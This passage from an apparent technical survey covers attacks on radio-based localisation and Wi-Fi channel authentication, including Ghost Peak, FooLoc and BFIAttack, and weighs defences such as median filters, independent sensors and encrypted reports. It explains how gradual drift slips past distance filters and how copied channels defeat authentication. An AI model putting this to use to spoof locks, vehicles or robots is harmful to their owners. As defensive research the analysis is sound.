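A system can also compare each measurement with earlier ones. According to Leu and colleagues, Apple's software for measuring distances between its own devices discards a reading that differs by more than a metre from the median of the last 11. When the researchers ran their tests, the software did not apply this rule to devices from other manufacturers.

A filter that takes the median of 11 readings should stop most of the errors Ghost Peak causes. To move the median, the attacker has to shorten at least 6 of the 11 readings. If each attempt independently succeeds 4 per cent of the time, the chance of this is less than 2 in a million. But the system has to collect several readings before it can react, which is a drawback for a door or car that has to respond quickly.

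The filter offers little protection against an attacker who can control the error. If each reading is slightly shorter than the one before, the median of the last 11 is the reading from six steps earlier. The attacker can therefore shorten the measured distance by almost 17 centimetres per reading without exceeding the one-metre limit. At ten readings a second, this looks like somebody approaching at 1.7 metres per second. A filter strict enough to reject these readings would also reject those from a person walking briskly towards the door.

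Checks based on physical speed limits have the same weakness. If a warehouse robot can't exceed 1.5 metres per second, its software can reject a position that jumps 5 metres in a second. But a false position passes the check if it moves slowly or stays 70 centimetres to one side of the true one. The innovation gate described earlier misses a steady error for much the same reason.

### Independent sensors and fallbacks

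A second sensor helps most when the attacker can't influence it. Wheel odometry doesn't use the radio channel, so an injected signal can't change it directly. But odometry drifts, and the filter that combines it with the radio position allows for this. If the allowed error is 2 per cent of the distance travelled, it reaches a metre after 50 metres. An attacker who gradually adds a metre to the radio position over that distance stays within the allowed error, and the filter then corrects the accurate odometry to match the false radio position.

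A camera that recognises markers at known positions would limit this, because its error doesn't grow with distance. If one filter combines the camera and radio positions, a manipulated radio position could still take over the combined estimate, as in the attack on Apollo. A separate safety scanner avoids this risk.

A model can also output an uncertainty estimate, so that a robot slows down when its position is unclear. This helps when an attack scatters the position estimates, but less so when the false positions agree with each other, as in the earlier example of FooLoc's targeted attack. An attacker who knows how the model calculates uncertainty could also choose a perturbation that keeps that estimate low.

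Comparing a neural network's result with that of a classical method is a stronger check when the two use different features of the signal. FooLoc misleads the network but not a classical angle calculation, so a large disagreement between the two would be a useful warning. However, a signal injected by an outsider may mislead both.

If the check fails, the system can switch to the classical method or stop. For channel prediction, the base station could request a conventional report from the phone, which uses airtime. An attacker could trigger this fallback, so the operator must be able to accept the slower service. Switching also achieves little if the attacker has corrupted the pilots that both methods use.

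### Why a channel is weak proof of identity

A receiver might also try to recognise a genuine device by its channel, which depends on the device's position and surroundings. Some Wi-Fi authentication systems do this, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* that an eavesdropper can often reconstruct enough of the channel to copy it.

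Their method, BFIAttack, uses the same kind of unencrypted beamforming reports as the attack on breathing monitors. The device that checks identity measures the channel from the access point and reports a compressed version, along with the average signal-to-noise ratio. If the device has one antenna, the report contains the channel's direction as a vector $\mathbf v$ of length 1. The channel's amplitude at access-point antenna $m$ is then

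$$|h_m| = \sigma\,|v_m|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the channel's overall strength. If the true amplitudes are 3 and 4, for example, the report contains 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the strength, 5, gives back 3 and 4. The eavesdropper gets only an average strength for all subcarriers, so the reconstruction isn't exact.

When the reporting device has several antennas, many channels can produce the same report. BFIAttack then searches for likely combinations of paths, discards those that don't fit the distance between the devices, and tries up to five of the remaining candidates. The table shows how often it succeeded against systems that recognise a device, recognise a person by their walk, or generate a secret key from the channel.

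| Use of the channel | One antenna, one attempt (%) | Several antennas, up to five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a device | 95.5 | 76.1 |
| Recognising a person | 92.6 | 70.3 |
| Generating a secret key | 94.2 | 72.7 |

The researchers captured real reports over the air. They list a receiver for the attacker but no transmitter, so they probably tested impersonation by giving the reconstructed channels directly to the recognition models. A real impostor would also have to compensate for their own channel to the victim. An attacker doesn't need to transmit to generate the key, so the key-generation result is closer to a complete attack.

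Reports captured on the first day still worked about as well against systems built from measurements on the fifth day, as long as nothing in the room moved. This is a basic problem with using the channel to identify a device. A copied report stays useful for as long as the channel is stable enough for the genuine device to pass, and a change in the room that makes the copy fail also makes the genuine device fail.

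Zhang and colleagues suggest using more packets and the channel's phase, and avoiding single-antenna devices. With 500 packets, the attack's success rate fell to 35 per cent, which is still far too high for a lock. Encrypting the reports would remove this source of information. It would also help against injected signals, because an outsider can learn much from the reports about a channel that RAFA's attacker has to treat as unknown.

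### Which defence covers which attack

In the table, "tested" means that researchers measured some protection, and "argued" means that the protection follows from how the defence works but none of the studies described here tested it directly. The last column covers both false training data and false reports from sensors.

| Defence | Injected signals | Dishonest transmitters | Moved objects | Poisoned data |
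|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, fresh pilots | Tested in simulation for Wi-Fi ranging; Ghost Peak bypassed them over the air in UWB | None | None | None |
| Spatial filtering | Argued, if the receiver has antennas to spare | None | None | None |
| More transmitters or receivers | Argued | Argued | Tested: two more transmitters cut Loki's average shift from 3.57 to 2.52 m | None |
| Excluding outlying sensors | Argued, if few sensors are affected | None | Argued, if few sensors are affected | Tested digitally on single false reports, with mixed results |
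| Checks over time | Argued for sudden errors, not slow drift | Argued for sudden errors | Argued for sudden errors | None |
| Comparison with a classical method | Argued, but both may fail | Argued for changes shared by all antennas | Argued, but both may fail | Argued, if the classical method uses no poisoned data |
| Independent sensors or safety stop | Argued | Argued, if the sensors are outside the transmitter's control | Argued | Argued |
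| Adversarial training | Tested in simulation | Tested on recordings | Argued | Tested digitally on false sensor reports |
| Checks on model updates | None | None | None | Tested digitally |
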